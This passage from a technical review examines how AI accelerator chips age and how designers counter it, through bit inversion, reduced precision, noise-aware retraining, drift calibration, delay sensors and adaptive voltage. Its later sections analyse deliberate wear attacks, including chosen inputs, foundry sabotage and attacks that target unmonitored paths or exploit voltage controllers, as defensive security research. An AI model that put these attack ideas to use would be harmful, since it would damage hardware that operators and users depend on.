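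A timer that rewrites the buffer with new random bits would fix the problem using very little of the chip's time. A 512-kilobyte buffer contains 65,536 words of 64 bits. Reading and rewriting them all, at one operation per cycle, would take about 131 microseconds at one gigahertz. Done once a minute, that is about two millionths of the chip's time. The healing instructions that Karimi and colleagues proposed took a similar share but achieved almost nothing, because the transistors recovered only during the pause. With the timer, the new values stay in the cells until the next rewrite, so each PMOS transistor recovers for about half of the month, and the typical cell's duty cycle over that month would be within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%.

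A customer who can only submit inputs can't change the weights but could send the same input repeatedly, which would keep writing the same activations to the same places. Gated-CNN would move some of these activations between banks, but an attacker who also chose the model could defeat it by making every layer fill all eight banks, so that none could switch off. Smaller layers might also work if their sizes kept bringing the most demanding layers back to the same banks. AlexNet's layer sizes happen to do this, which is why it benefited least. Choosing the starting bank at random would prevent such patterns, and random inversion would balance the banks that can't switch off.

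Random inversion does not protect the pass transistors from HCI. A program that constantly reads the same addresses wears out the pass transistors there regardless of what the cells contain, and the chip would have to move the data to spread the damage.

A dishonest foundry could disable the defence by fixing the random bit at 0. As with the sign selector, this would not cause wrong answers, so to detect it a tester would need a way to bypass the decoder and check whether repeated writes of the same weight leave different patterns in memory.

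## Adjusting the neural network to an aged chip

Balancing the stress on a multiplier or a memory slows its wear but can't restore lost speed. Once a MAC unit is too slow for its clock, the operator can still change the computation instead of the circuit. A timing error occurs only when the data uses a slow path, so a worn unit can avoid these errors if its numbers have fewer bits. The operator can also train the network to tolerate some wrong sums. Both methods change only software, so they could work on chips already in service.

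### Fewer bits, shorter paths

Salamin and colleagues were the first to use quantization against aging. In their scheme, a new chip multiplies 8-bit activations by 8-bit weights and has no guardband for aging. As the transistors slow down, software quantizes the network to fewer bits so each multiplication still finishes within the original clock period.

For example, an activation of 181 (10110101 in binary) multiplied by a weight of 107 (01101011) gives 19,367. On the most worn chip in the study, activations have 5 bits and weights have 4. Rounding 181 to the nearest multiple of 8 gives 184, and rounding 107 to the nearest multiple of 16 gives 112. The multiplier receives 10111000 and 01110000 and returns 20,608, which is 6.4% too high but arrives on time.

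An 8-bit multiplier forms 64 one-bit products and adds them up in columns. With these operands, 44 of the 64 are always 0, because at least one of the two bits is a padding zero. The seven rightmost columns contain only these zeros, so no carry can start there and travel to the top bit. The seven lowest bits of the running sum are also always 0, so the 22-bit adder has to add only 15 columns.

The padding can also go on the left. The multiplier then receives 23 and 7 as 00010111 and 00000111, and the product fits in the nine lowest bits, so the upper columns stay idle. Which side is faster depends on how many bits were removed. With padding on the right, software has to shift the result back by seven places, which it can do when storing or reading it.

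Salamin and colleagues choose the precision for a given threshold shift as follows:

1. Calculate the aged MAC unit's delay for every combination of α bits removed from the activations and β bits removed from the weights, with padding on either side.
2. Discard the combinations that miss the clock period.
3. Of the rest, take the one with the smallest √(α² + β²). If two tie, keep more bits in the activations.
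4. Quantize the network to that precision with each of five published methods, test the results and keep the most accurate version. A user who has set a limit on accuracy loss can stop at the first version that meets it.

The fourth step took up to an hour per network. Simply cutting the low bits off an 8-bit network lost too much accuracy, so the quantization method has to set a new scale for the weights and activations. The best method varied with the network and the precision, and the two simplest were never the best.

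The table gives the chosen precision and the accuracy lost on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, relative to the original 32-bit network. A shift of 50 millivolts corresponds to ten years of use.

| Threshold shift | 10 mV | 20 mV | 30 mV | 40 mV | 50 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per activation | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Bits per weight | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.29% | 0.73% | 1.09% |
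| ResNet-101 | 0.26% | 0.36% | 1.28% | 0.97% | 1.84% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.27% | 0.36% | 0.97% | 1.47% | 2.37% |
| AlexNet | 0.28% | 0.54% | 0.99% | 2.72% | 4.00% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.55% | 1.51% | 3.61% | 6.03% | 7.83% |
| Average of ten networks | 0.24% | 0.45% | 1.11% | 1.80% | 2.96% |

ResNet-101 does better at 40 millivolts than at 30, which shows a weakness in the third step. A precision that is fast enough at 40 millivolts is also fast enough at 30, so a better choice was available at 30 than the one the rule gave. Testing every combination would avoid this but take longer.

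In return for these losses, the MAC unit stays 23% faster than one with a full guardband. It also uses 46% less energy on average across the five levels of aging, partly because fewer bits switch. A designer could keep more accuracy by accepting less speed. With a 9% guardband, 5-bit activations and 7-bit weights are enough for all ten years, and the average accuracy loss is 1.11%. That unit would still be about 13% faster than the fully guardbanded one.

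Most of the decline in accuracy may come early, although Salamin and colleagues describe it as graceful. By the sixth-root law, a chip that reaches 50 millivolts in ten years passes 20 after about two weeks and 40 after 2.6 years. It would need the lowest precision from then on, which is almost three-quarters of its life, and its average accuracy loss over the ten years would be about 2.6%. Salamin and colleagues suggest that aging starts more slowly, reaching 20 millivolts after one or two years.

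The method also depends on the network tolerating fewer bits. SqueezeNet, which is unusually compact by design, lost the most accuracy. A chip built around 4-bit multipliers already uses fewer bits to gain speed, so there would be little left to remove.

### Changing the order of the sum

Some timing errors can be avoided without losing precision. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) summarises the group's READ method, which changes the order in which a MAC unit adds up its products. The new order is meant to stop the running sum from switching between positive and negative, because each switch changes most of the leading bits at once.

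Suppose four activations are all 1 and their weights are 3, −5, 4 and −1. The running sum goes 3, −2, 2, 1 and changes sign twice. If the positive weights come first, it goes 3, 7, 2, 1 and never changes sign, but the final sum is still 1.

An array must use the same weight order for many outputs at once, and an order that suits one output may not suit another. READ therefore groups outputs whose weights have similar patterns of signs before it sorts the weights. On the image networks ResNet-18 and VGG-16, sorting alone reduced timing errors 4.9-fold on average, and grouping before sorting reduced them 7.8-fold.

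Software can do the sorting once, before deployment, and needs no labelled data. However, the method relies on ReLU, a function that replaces every negative activation with zero. Many large language models use other functions that can output negative values, so the sign of a weight no longer predicts the sign of its product with an activation. Sorting also only reduces errors, which may not be enough on a badly worn chip, whereas the reduced-precision method is designed to prevent them altogether.

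A designer of a new chip could build the loss of precision into the circuit. In *ARCSyn*, Dai, Shu and colleagues describe software that adds switches to selected gates. When an aging sensor detects that the circuit is nearly too slow, the switches replace those gates' outputs with a constant 0 or 1, which shortens the slow paths but makes some results slightly wrong. In simulations of small 7-nanometre circuits, including multipliers, this made the average lifetime 9.5 times as long and increased the circuit area by 3.72%.

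The modified circuits spend most of that lifetime in approximate mode. They gave exact results for only 3.69 years and approximate results for another 43.64, whereas the original circuits' lifetime was defined as five years. By the sixth-root law, a 9.5-fold longer life corresponds to about 45% more added delay. Dai and colleagues limited the size of the errors but did not run a neural network on the circuits.

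### Training the network to expect errors

Sarmadi and colleagues let the errors happen and tried to make the network less sensitive to them. They simulated a whole network, rather than a single MAC unit, as a 14-nanometre circuit. The network recognises handwritten digits and has 80 neurons in four layers, each neuron with its own MAC unit. The circuit has 1.3 million cells, the small blocks of gates from which design software assembles a chip. They ran 500 images through the circuit with no guardband.

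They express aging as a duty cycle, from 0% for a new chip to 100% for constant stress. At 0.8 volts and a clock period of 0.185 nanoseconds, accuracy had fallen by 30% at an aging level of 30%, and by up to 70% at a level of 35%. At 0.6 volts and 0.305 nanoseconds, it fell by about half at a level of 20%. (The paper gives this drop as 50% in its introduction and 55% in its results.)

By the duty-cycle law in the first section, a path with a duty cycle of 0.2 gains 79% as much delay as one at 0.5, a typical value in normal use. A level of 20% is therefore more severe than it sounds, and does not mean a fifth of a chip's life. Without a guardband, this small network would fail in ordinary use.

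The fall is steep because errors build up from layer to layer. ReLU removes some of them by turning wrong negative values into zero, but by the last layer the neuron for the correct digit no longer stands out.

Ideally, training would minimise the mistakes of the new circuit and the aged one together. That requires calculating how each weight affects the output of the aged hardware, which Sarmadi and colleagues considered infeasible. They imitated the errors with random noise instead, in three ways:

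- **Feature noise.** They compared each layer's outputs (its features) in the aged and new circuits and calculated the mean and spread of the differences. During training, they added random numbers with the same mean and spread, averaged over the levels of aging. At 0.8 volts and an aging level of 45%, this raised accuracy by about 52 percentage points. The original network had probably kept no more than 30% of its accuracy by then, so the retrained one would have kept about 80% at best.
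- **Gradient noise.** They added random numbers to the gradients, the values that tell the training software how to change each weight. At 0.6 volts and a level of 20%, accuracy rose by up to 25 points, recovering about half of the loss. At 0.8 volts, the retrained network did better above a level of 30% but worse below it, so the owner of a new chip would pay for protection that it does not yet need.
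- **Both together.** This did not work at either voltage.

Feature noise was the best of the three retraining methods, but slowing the clock slightly protected accuracy better. At 0.8 volts, with a clock period of 0.190 nanoseconds, 2.7% longer than the original, the network kept its accuracy almost to the end of the chip's life without retraining. With feature noise and a period of 0.187 nanoseconds, it kept most of its accuracy up to a level of nearly 50%. Retraining therefore allowed a 1.6% shorter clock period but gave less protection. At 0.6 volts, the periods were 0.315 nanoseconds without retraining and 0.313 nanoseconds with it, a difference of 0.6%.

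A 2.7% guardband was nearly enough, which is surprising because Salamin and colleagues calculated 23% for a MAC unit with the same end-of-life shift. One likely reason is that timing analysis counts the slowest path even if the data never uses it, while Sarmadi and colleagues ran real images. If so, designers could recover much of the lost speed by fitting the guardband to ordinary data, but this would be risky on a chip under attack because an attacker can choose data that uses the slowest path.

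### Recalibrating a chip in service

A chip's wear depends on its temperature and its work, so neither a precision chosen at the factory nor a single round of retraining will suit it for ever. An operator would have to repeat the adjustment:

1. Take the chip out of service and measure how much it has slowed.
2. Choose a precision, or a set of weights, for that amount of wear.
3. Check the chosen version on the chip.
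4. Load it and return the chip to service.
5. Measure again before the chip is likely to outgrow the setting.

The most developed versions of this routine are for analog accelerators, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiply inside the memory. The conductance drifts over time, which changes the weights. This drift is a different fault from a timing error, but correcting it takes similar resources.

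Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA*, leave the drifted weights W in place and add a small correction to each layer. For an input X, the layer's output becomes

Y = M ∘ (XW + (XA)B)

where A and B are thin matrices and M is a list of numbers that scales each output separately. The software adjusts A, B and M until the layer's outputs match those of the original network running on a GPU. The correction for the image classifier ResNet-50 has 2.34% as many numbers as the network has weights.

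Calibration takes very little data. With drift of 20%, the accuracy of a smaller classifier, ResNet-20, fell from 65.6% to 45.05%. Calibration with ten images brought it back to 63.55%. Ordinary retraining reached only 47.10% with the same ten images, and needed about 2,000 images to match calibration. The images don't need labels, because the original network supplies the target for every layer. ResNet-50 recovered less fully, reaching 69.53% compared with its original 75.73%.

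A later paper from the same group, *VeRA+* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2026), does all the training before the chip enters use. It simulates drift at a series of times, each 1.5 times the last, and trains a new correction whenever accuracy might fall below a limit. The chip stores the corrections and uses a timer to switch between them. For ResNet-20, 11 corrections took up 5.15 kilobytes and added 3.5% to the chip's area and 4.5% to its energy use. After ten years of simulated drift, they raised accuracy from 9.1% to 66.9%, compared with 68.8% for a new chip.

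Dong and colleagues use several corrections because a network trained for the first hours of drift fails after years, and one trained for years of drift handles the small early changes badly. Sarmadi and colleagues averaged their noise over all levels of aging, which may be one reason their retrained network still lost accuracy.

Such corrections might not transfer well to a worn digital chip. Drift changes a weight in the same way for every input, so a fixed correction can largely cancel it, but a timing error depends on the numbers being multiplied and on those multiplied before them. The analog designs also compute the correction in separate digital circuits that don't drift, whereas a digital accelerator would compute it on the same worn MAC units.

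### Is it practical for large language models?

Reduced precision looks easier to manage than retraining. The precision depends only on the wear, so an operator could prepare six versions of a model for all chips of the same design, one for new chips and one for each level in the table. Retraining for each chip's errors could require thousands of versions. For 10,000 chips, separate 16-gigabyte copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 160 terabytes. Corrections like those of Dong and colleagues would be much smaller. For a square layer with 4,096 inputs and matrices four columns wide, their formula gives a correction with 0.22% as many values as the layer has weights.

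Calibration can require little data and computation. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a way to prepare language models for analog chips using about 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per task. The software sets almost everything before deployment, including an allowance for the drift expected at a given age. In chips that use phase-change memory, the only later measurement is how much drift has changed the signal's strength. Running 8,192 tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 130 trillion operations, which a modern accelerator can do in roughly a second. Fully retraining the same model with a common training method would need about 128 gigabytes of memory and far more computation.

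Validating the adjusted network takes more work than adjusting it. Measuring an accuracy of 75% to within one percentage point takes about 7,500 labelled questions, and one score is weak evidence of how well a model performs across the many purposes people use it for. The operator would also have to repeat any safety tests on each version, since changes in precision can alter a model's answers.

With reduced precision, the operator can do that work once per version instead of once per chip. Integer arithmetic is exact, so a worn chip that makes no timing errors returns the same bits as a new one. The operator can therefore check a chip by running the same data on it and on a healthy chip and comparing the outputs. The data does not need labels. If each MAC unit completes 3 billion multiplications without an error, which takes three seconds at one gigahertz, its error rate on that kind of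 data is very probably below one in a billion. This check does not work for a network retrained to tolerate errors, because its outputs on a worn chip are expected to differ from those on a healthy one.

Downtime should also be short, since it consists mainly of the test and loading new weights. But all the MAC units in an array share a clock, and a large model is often spread over many chips. The slowest unit may therefore determine the precision for all the units, unless the operator can bypass it.

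No published study has tested this routine on a large language model running on aged digital hardware. Dong and colleagues did include BERT in their drift simulations, and it was much more robust than the image networks. On a five-class sentiment test, its accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 50.3% over ten simulated years, and the correction brought it back to 53.5%.

Other evidence suggests that some parts of a language model are far more sensitive to errors than others. Li and colleagues injected errors into several models and found that a few large errors in either of two steps in each layer did severe damage. These are the step that combines the results of attention and the last step of the feed-forward block that follows. The steps that prepare the inputs to attention tolerated both rare large errors and frequent small ones. The tolerable error rate ranges from one in ten million to one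 in a thousand, according to earlier work that Xie and colleagues cite. An operator could therefore use the safest precision only for the sensitive steps and accept occasional errors elsewhere.

### When the wear is deliberate

Nobody has tested these methods against an attack, and their design assumptions suggest several problems.

First, the chip may wear more than the scheme was planned for. Suppose that an attack shortens a chip's life 7.1-fold, as the program by Mashburn and colleagues did on a processor core. A chip that should take ten years to reach a shift of 50 millivolts would reach it in 17 months, and after ten years the shift would be about 69 millivolts. By then the scheme could offset little further slowing, because even cutting both operands to 4 bits shortens the delay by only about 23%. Rewired adders can increase the delay of an array multiplier by up to 29%, which would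 probably also exceed what the scheme can offset. The operator would then have to slow the clock.

Choosing the setting by the chip's age, as Dong and colleagues propose for drift, would make this worse. The chip would still be using the 17-month setting when it needed the ten-year one, so the operator has to measure the wear.

An attack wears some transistors much more than others, so an average measurement of threshold shift might look normal while one path is already too slow. Salamin and colleagues instead assume that every transistor has aged by the same worst-case amount, and Sarmadi and colleagues also age every cell equally.

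The operator could get round this by trying the settings on the chip instead of looking them up in a table. Removing zero to four bits from each operand, with padding on either side, gives at most 50 settings. At three seconds each, the comparison with a healthy chip would take up to two and a half minutes. Wear on a single path might be easier to avoid than general wear, because one of the settings may leave that path idle. The test data would need to include inputs chosen to use the slowest paths, since random data might miss the path an attacker targeted.

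Padding also causes some wear. On the most worn chip, it holds seven of the 16 operand bits at 0, which keeps some PMOS transistors under constant stress. This wear does no harm while the affected paths are idle, but it may leave the chip too slow to return to full precision, even at a clock speed that would otherwise have been safe. Sign selectors could not help with padding on the right, because negation leaves those zeros unchanged.

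A more basic weakness of retraining is that the noise used in training may look nothing like the chip's errors. Suppose that one product in a thousand is wrong by 32,768, the value of its top bit, and the rest are right. These errors have a standard deviation of about 1,036. Bell-shaped noise with the same standard deviation disturbs every product a little but practically never changes one by 32,768. A network trained on this noise learns to tolerate many small errors but is not exposed to large ones. Adding up many products reduces this difference somewhat, but the fragile steps in a language model are the ones that a few large errors can ruin.

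On an aged chip, the same inputs tend to cause errors each time, so an attacker who knew which circuit path was worn could search for inputs that repeatedly produce wrong results. Training with random noise does not prepare a network for such inputs.

A more faithful method would run the network on the worn chip during training and calculate the weight updates on a healthy machine. Sarmadi and colleagues mention earlier work that did this with analog hardware. The network would then learn from the chip's real errors, but only those present during training. In Sarmadi and colleagues' own simulation at 0.8 volts, the accuracy loss rose from 30% to up to 70% as the aging level went from 30% to 35%. By the duty-cycle law, that step increases the added delay by only about 4%, an increase a year-old chip would reach after another three months of the same use.

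Recalibration could also hide an attack. If software lowers the precision automatically and accuracy stays acceptable, the owner may not notice that a chip is wearing out several times too fast. Recording each chip's settings would let the owner use recalibration to detect abnormal wear. Under the sixth-root law, the threshold shift should grow by only about 7% each time a chip's age increases by half, so a sudden jump would stand out. An attack that began on the first day would follow the same curve at a higher level, so the owner could detect it only by comparing the chip with others that had done similar work. If a foundry had rewired the whole batch, all of its chips would look equally worn, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the attack.

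## Delay sensors and adaptive supply voltage

Recalibrating a network takes the chip out of service, but sensors on the chip can measure its delay while it runs. A controller can then raise the supply voltage to make the transistors faster again, a technique called adaptive voltage scaling. Engineers developed it mainly to save power, since it lets a chip run with only a small guardband. A small guardband also leaves less margin to absorb an attack, so the chip's safety depends on which signal paths the sensors cover.

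### Copies of the slowest path

The simplest sensor is a replica circuit, a chain of spare gates with about the same delay as the critical path. If a test signal takes too long to pass through the chain, the real path is probably close to failing. Early replicas were chains of inverters. Ernst, Kim and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Razor* that such a chain responds to changes that affect the whole chip but misses local ones, such as a voltage drop in one corner. Its delay also varies with voltage and temperature differently from the delay of a path with more complex gates.

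A tunable replica partly solves the second problem, because engineers can adjust its delay after manufacture. *Resilient Microprocessor Design for Dynamic Variation Tolerance* (Bowman, 2010) describes a 45-nanometre Intel test processor with replicas tuned to the slowest paths in each pipeline stage. The replicas took up 0.8% of the core's area, or 2.2% with the circuits that control the clock and recover from errors. The whole scheme increased power use by 0.6%.

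A replica needs its own guardband because it has to fail before any real path in its stage does, as *A 45 nm Resilient Microprocessor Core for Dynamic Variation Tolerance* explains. It also ages according to its own inputs. *Tunable Replica Circuits and Adaptive Voltage-Frequency Techniques* (Tschanz et al., 2009) measured how constant stress, alternating stress and recovery changed the delay of replicas on a test chip. If a replica's input alternates evenly between 0 and 1, its duty cycle stays at 0.5 whatever program the chip runs, so an attack that holds a real path's gates at 0 does not affect the replica.

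### Detectors on real paths

A path-margin monitor sits at the end of a real path and checks whether the signal settles at least a set time before the clock edge. If it doesn't, the monitor gives a warning while the stored value is still correct. Engineers often call this a canary circuit, though some use that name for replicas too.

Mashburn and colleagues give no area or power figures for such monitors. The monitors use much the same parts as the late-signal detectors described below, so they probably take up a similar area per monitored path. A monitor can also slow the path it measures. Darvishi (2026), in *GRACIDIT*, cites an FPGA design whose monitors added 31 to 40 picoseconds of delay when placed close to the wire, and considerably more when placed further away. At one gigahertz, 31 picoseconds is 3% of the clock period.

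Razor, designed by Ernst and colleagues, detects a late signal after it has caused an error. A flip-flop stores the signal at the clock edge, and a shadow latch stores it again half a cycle later. If the two values differ, the processor replaces the first with the second, which is correct as long as the signal reached the latch in time.

In the small Razor processor, only 192 of the 2,408 flip-flops needed a shadow latch. The simulated power overhead was 3.1%, nearly all of it from 2,498 delay buffers. These buffers slow down the short paths that lead to each Razor flip-flop. Without them, a signal that arrives very early for the next cycle would look the same as one that is late for the current cycle.

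In the same study, Ernst and colleagues ran an 18-bit multiplier on an FPGA with random operands at 90 megahertz and gradually lowered its voltage. The first errors appeared at 1.54 volts. At 1.52 volts, one multiplication in 1.8 billion was wrong, and at 1.34 volts, one in 20 was. An aging multiplier would probably also fail gradually on random data, which would give a controller time to act.

*A Self Tuning DVS Processor* (Das and colleagues, 2006) reported the first Razor chip, with measurements from 33 copies. *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction* (Bull, Das and colleagues, 2011) described a faster processor with late-signal detectors on 503 of its 2,976 registers. In simulation, the detectors used 5.7% of the processor's power, the delay buffers 1.3% and two extra pipeline stages 2.4%. These additions let the processor run without most of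 its safety margin, which cut the power of a batch of 87 chips by 52% at one gigahertz.

Intel's test processor also had late-signal detectors in 12% of its flip-flops, which allowed a comparison of the two kinds of sensor on one chip. With a 10% dip in supply voltage, the detectors allowed 16% more work per second than a conventional design, and the replicas allowed 12% more. The detectors did better because they respond only when a program uses a slow path.

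A late-signal detector covers every path that ends at its flip-flop, but it reports nothing until a signal travels along the worn path. A path can wear out while holding a constant value, which never causes an error.

### Monitors for sudden faults

Some attackers cause timing errors directly by disturbing a chip's clock, voltage or temperature. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a small sensor that detects these attacks. The sensor matches an adjustable delay line to the width of the clock pulse and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount.

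On 65-nanometre test chips, the sensor detected a 120-millivolt voltage dip that lasted nine nanoseconds and heating by a hot-air gun at 1,200 °C per minute. It raised no alarm when a test chamber warmed the chip from −40 °C to 125 °C at 2 °C per minute, because it constantly readjusts its delay line to follow slow changes. He and colleagues list device aging among the changes it should follow, so the sensor is of no use against gradual wear.

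The delay line's setting could still give a rough measure of aging in each region of the chip, although not in any particular data path. As the sensor's own transistors age, the line needs a shorter setting to match the same clock pulse, and the chip could record this change. A 28-nanometre layout of the sensor takes up 459 square micrometres, so 64 of them would need only about 0.03 square millimetres. No one has tested the sensor for measuring aging.

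| Sensor | What it covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tunable replica (Intel) | No data path; a copy for each pipeline stage | 0.8% area, 2.2% with recovery circuits; 0.6% power |
| Path-margin monitor | Chosen real paths | 31 to 40 picoseconds of added delay in one FPGA design |
| Late-signal detector (Intel) | All paths ending at 12% of flip-flops | 2.2% area, 3.8% with buffers and recovery circuits; 0.9% power |
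| Late-signal detector (ARM) | All paths ending at 17% of registers | 9.4% power, including buffers and extra stages |
| Timing-fault monitor | The clock and local conditions | 1,500 square micrometres and 0.487 milliwatts each |

None of these chips is a commercial AI accelerator. The closest is a 22-nanometre graphics core that He and colleagues cite as an example of replica circuits in use. These projects show that the sensors work in silicon, but a buyer can't infer from them which sensors a given AI chip contains or which of its paths they cover.

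### Why repeating a calculation is not enough

A processor with late-signal detectors can discard a wrong result and run the instruction again. This works well after a brief voltage dip, because the supply has usually recovered by the second attempt. But a worn path is just as slow the second time, so the instruction could keep failing if the processor repeats it at full speed.

The ARM processor therefore repeats a failed instruction at half the clock speed. Intel's can do the same, or it can issue the instruction several times in a row at full speed and keep only the last result. The earlier attempts leave the right values on the wires, so fewer signals have to change on the last one. Repeating the instruction at full speed needed about 46% fewer recovery cycles than halving the clock speed. Razor's original version avoids the problem by using the value in the shadow latch.

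All these methods correct the result of a calculation on a worn path, but the error and the delay recur when similar data arrives again. Suppose that one instruction in 100 uses the worn path and each recovery takes 20 cycles. The processor then needs 120 cycles for work that used to take 100. It would be better to slow the clock by 5% and have no errors. Intel's test processor has a controller that counts recovery cycles and lowers the clock speed when errors persist.

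Recovery is harder in a systolic array because all its elements work in step. If one stops to correct a product, its neighbours must wait. If each element in a 256 by 256 array makes an error once in a million cycles, an error occurs somewhere in the array in about 6% of cycles. Li and colleagues consider Razor unsuitable for large accelerators.

Paul, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Power Efficient DNN Accelerator Design on Reconfigurable Platform*, used Razor in an accelerator mainly to set the voltage. They simulated an FPGA version of Google's TPU with a detector in every MAC unit. Their version of Razor computes each result twice, which doubles the number of multipliers and adders. They divided the array into regions with separate supplies. The controller raises a region's voltage by one step if any MAC unit in it reports an error, and otherwise lowers it by the same amount.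 This keeps each region close to the voltage at which errors begin. The scheme remains a simulation because current FPGAs can't supply different voltages to different regions.

### Raising the voltage as the chip ages

Xie and colleagues simulated ten years of adaptive voltage scaling in a 14-nanometre systolic array. The clock period is 1.6 nanoseconds and the critical path takes 1.542 nanoseconds before aging, so the chip begins with a margin of less than 4%. The supply starts at 0.90 volts, and the controller raises it by 10 millivolts whenever aging makes the critical path take longer than the clock period.

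After ten years, the supply has reached 1.02 volts. The higher voltage restores the speed but also makes the transistors age faster, so the next increase comes sooner than it otherwise would.

| After ten years | Constant 0.90 volts | Adaptive voltage |
|---|---|---|
| PMOS threshold shift | 73.1 mV | 105.3 mV |
| NMOS threshold shift | 46.1 mV | 85.1 mV |
| Average power | 0.85 W | 1.03 W |

The adaptive chip's PMOS threshold voltage rises by 32 millivolts more than it would at a constant supply voltage. More than a quarter of the 120-millivolt supply increase therefore offsets wear that the increase itself caused. For the NMOS transistors, the share is about a third.

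This is still better than running at 1.02 volts from the first day, which Xie and colleagues calculate would shift the PMOS threshold by 130.7 millivolts. Some earlier methods estimated aging as if the chip ran this way, and they overstated it because they left out the years at lower voltage and the recovery between periods of stress.

### Letting some operations run late

The simulated controller raises the voltage at the first sign of a late signal, even if the resulting errors would make no difference to the neural network. Xie and colleagues propose a more patient policy:

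1. Inject errors into one type of operation in the network, and find the highest error rate that lowers accuracy by no more than 0.5%.
2. Calculate how slow the critical path can become before it causes errors at that rate.
3. Raise the voltage only when the path reaches this new limit.

The evaluation used LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the task of predicting the last word of a passage. Each layer has an attention block, which relates words to one another, followed by a feed-forward block. The table gives the results for nine types of operation after ten years.

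| Operation | Final voltage | PMOS shift | Average power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late signals allowed | 1.02 V | 105.3 mV | None |
| Attention output projection | 1.01 V | 99.7 mV | 3.1% |
| Feed-forward down projection | 0.99 V | 90.8 mV | 7.8% |
| Attention key projection | 0.94 V | 79.0 mV | 14.3% |
| Each of the other six | 0.90 V | 73.1 mV | 17.0% |

The average saving is 14.0%. For six operations, the voltage never has to rise, which cuts the PMOS shift by 30.6% and the NMOS shift by 45.8%. The output and down projections gain little because they are the two error-sensitive steps that Li and colleagues identified. Both come just before normalisation, which rescales a layer's values.

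The average saving may be hard to achieve on a real chip. It is calculated as though each operation had its own array with its own ten-year history, but an accelerator normally runs all nine operations on the same transistors. If the voltage stays the same throughout a layer, the output projection determines that voltage, and the saving falls to about 3%.

The controller could change the voltage between operations, but each drop could cause errors through short-term aging. The limits for the tolerant operations would have to allow for these errors. Another option is to reserve some arrays for the two sensitive operations. The limits also appear to come from testing one operation at a time, so errors in several operations at once might lower accuracy by more than 0.5%.

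### Using slow paths less often

Li and colleagues describe two related methods from their group. One, READ, reorders weights and reduced timing errors by a factor of up to 37.9. In the image networks, it worked better in the later layers, which have more outputs to sort into groups with similar signs.

READ could make adaptive voltage scaling more effective. If data uses the slow paths less often, the same amount of aging causes fewer errors, and the controller can wait longer before it raises the voltage. Xie and colleagues did not simulate this combination.

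The other method, AVATAR, is a design tool that calculates how fast a chip can safely run a particular program. Conventional tools find the slowest signal in the program and then add fixed margins, here 15% for aging and 5% for manufacturing variation. AVATAR instead simulates the program to measure how often each wire switches, uses this to estimate how much aging will shift each transistor's threshold, and then follows signals through the aged circuit cycle by cycle. It sets the clock period to the average delay plus three standard deviations.

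At 0.8 volts, AVATAR allowed a convolutional network to run at 936 megahertz, compared with 868 using the fixed margins and about 833 using ordinary timing analysis. A matrix multiplication program reached 989 megahertz, compared with 916 using the fixed margins. The gains over ordinary timing analysis were 12% for the network and 19% for matrix multiplication, well below the 65% for a simple sorting program, which seldom uses the slowest paths.

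AVATAR calculates a separate shift for each transistor, so a designer could use it to predict the damage from a known attack program. But a clock speed chosen for one program is safe only if the chip's aging matches what was assumed in the calculation. If a previous customer wore out a path that the convolutional network uses, 936 megahertz could be too fast.

### Wear that the sensors miss

None of these sensors or controllers was designed to detect deliberate wear, so their resistance to it has to be inferred. Their most obvious weakness is that an attacker can target a path without a monitor. The time needed to wear out such a path depends strongly on how many paths the designers monitored.

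Suppose designers put a detector on every flip-flop whose slowest path takes up more than 90% of the clock period. A path just below this limit has to slow by 11% before it fails. At constant voltage, the Targeted Wearout Attack, which shortens a path's life 7.1-fold, would slow it that much in about 16 months. If the designers also covered paths that take up 85% to 90% of the period, the attacker would have to slow a path by almost 18%. This would take 21 years under the sixth-root law, or about seven under a fourth-root law, which is closer to the MAGIC results.

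A slightly wider selection could therefore be a strong defence against malicious programs. It is weaker against rewired adders, which can slow an array multiplier by a further 29%. Intel's detectors covered 12% of the core's flip-flops and took up 2.2% of its area. At the same rate, covering all the flip-flops would take up about 18% of the area, not counting the delay buffers.

Replicas can help if designers make them slower than necessary. As with a wider guardband, about 3.5% of extra delay would be enough for a replica to warn of the same attack in time over a planned life of five years. The chip would lose a similar amount of speed, or use more power, for its whole life, and a stronger attack would still get past it.

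Targeted wear also breaks an assumption in the simulation by Xie and colleagues, which gives every gate the average duty cycle and averages the delays of the 100 slowest paths. If an attack slowed one of those paths by 14%, the average would rise by only 0.14%. A controller that relied on this average would leave the voltage unchanged while the worn path made errors.

### Errors that look normal

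A controller that tolerates some errors can miss an attack even when its sensors work. Suppose one MAC unit in a 256-by-256 array gets one result in ten wrong. The average error rate across the array is about 1.5 in a million, which many operations could tolerate if the errors were spread out. But these errors all come from one unit and keep damaging the same outputs.

Counting errors separately for each unit would expose this, and so would the position of the errors. Natural aging should trigger detectors on many similar paths at about the same time, whereas an attack on one path would trigger only a few. Each detector in the ARM processor has an extra bit that records whether it has ever reported an error. This bit makes the detector 10% larger, and Bull and colleagues suggest leaving it out of production chips because engineers need it only during development, but it would be worth keeping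 in a chip that might be attacked.

This comparison has to include different paths within a MAC unit as well as the same path in different units, because malicious inputs could wear out the same path in many units at once.

### Using the controller to wear out the chip

An attacker might also want the sensors to detect damage. If one path wears out and its detector reports errors, the controller raises the voltage for every transistor on the same supply. Damaging one path could therefore speed up the aging of all the others on that supply and increase the owner's power bill. In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, the higher voltage added 39 millivolts to the NMOS shift alone, and that part does not recover.

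An attacker may be able to raise the voltage without wearing out the chip first. Razor's controller raises the voltage whenever a program makes heavy use of slow paths, so a customer could send data chosen to use those paths and keep the voltage high for as long as the program runs. Razor's controller lowers the voltage again when the program stops, but the controller in Xie and colleagues' simulation never lowers it. If a real chip worked the same way as the simulation, a few hours of unusual heat or data that uses slow paths could raise its voltage permanently.

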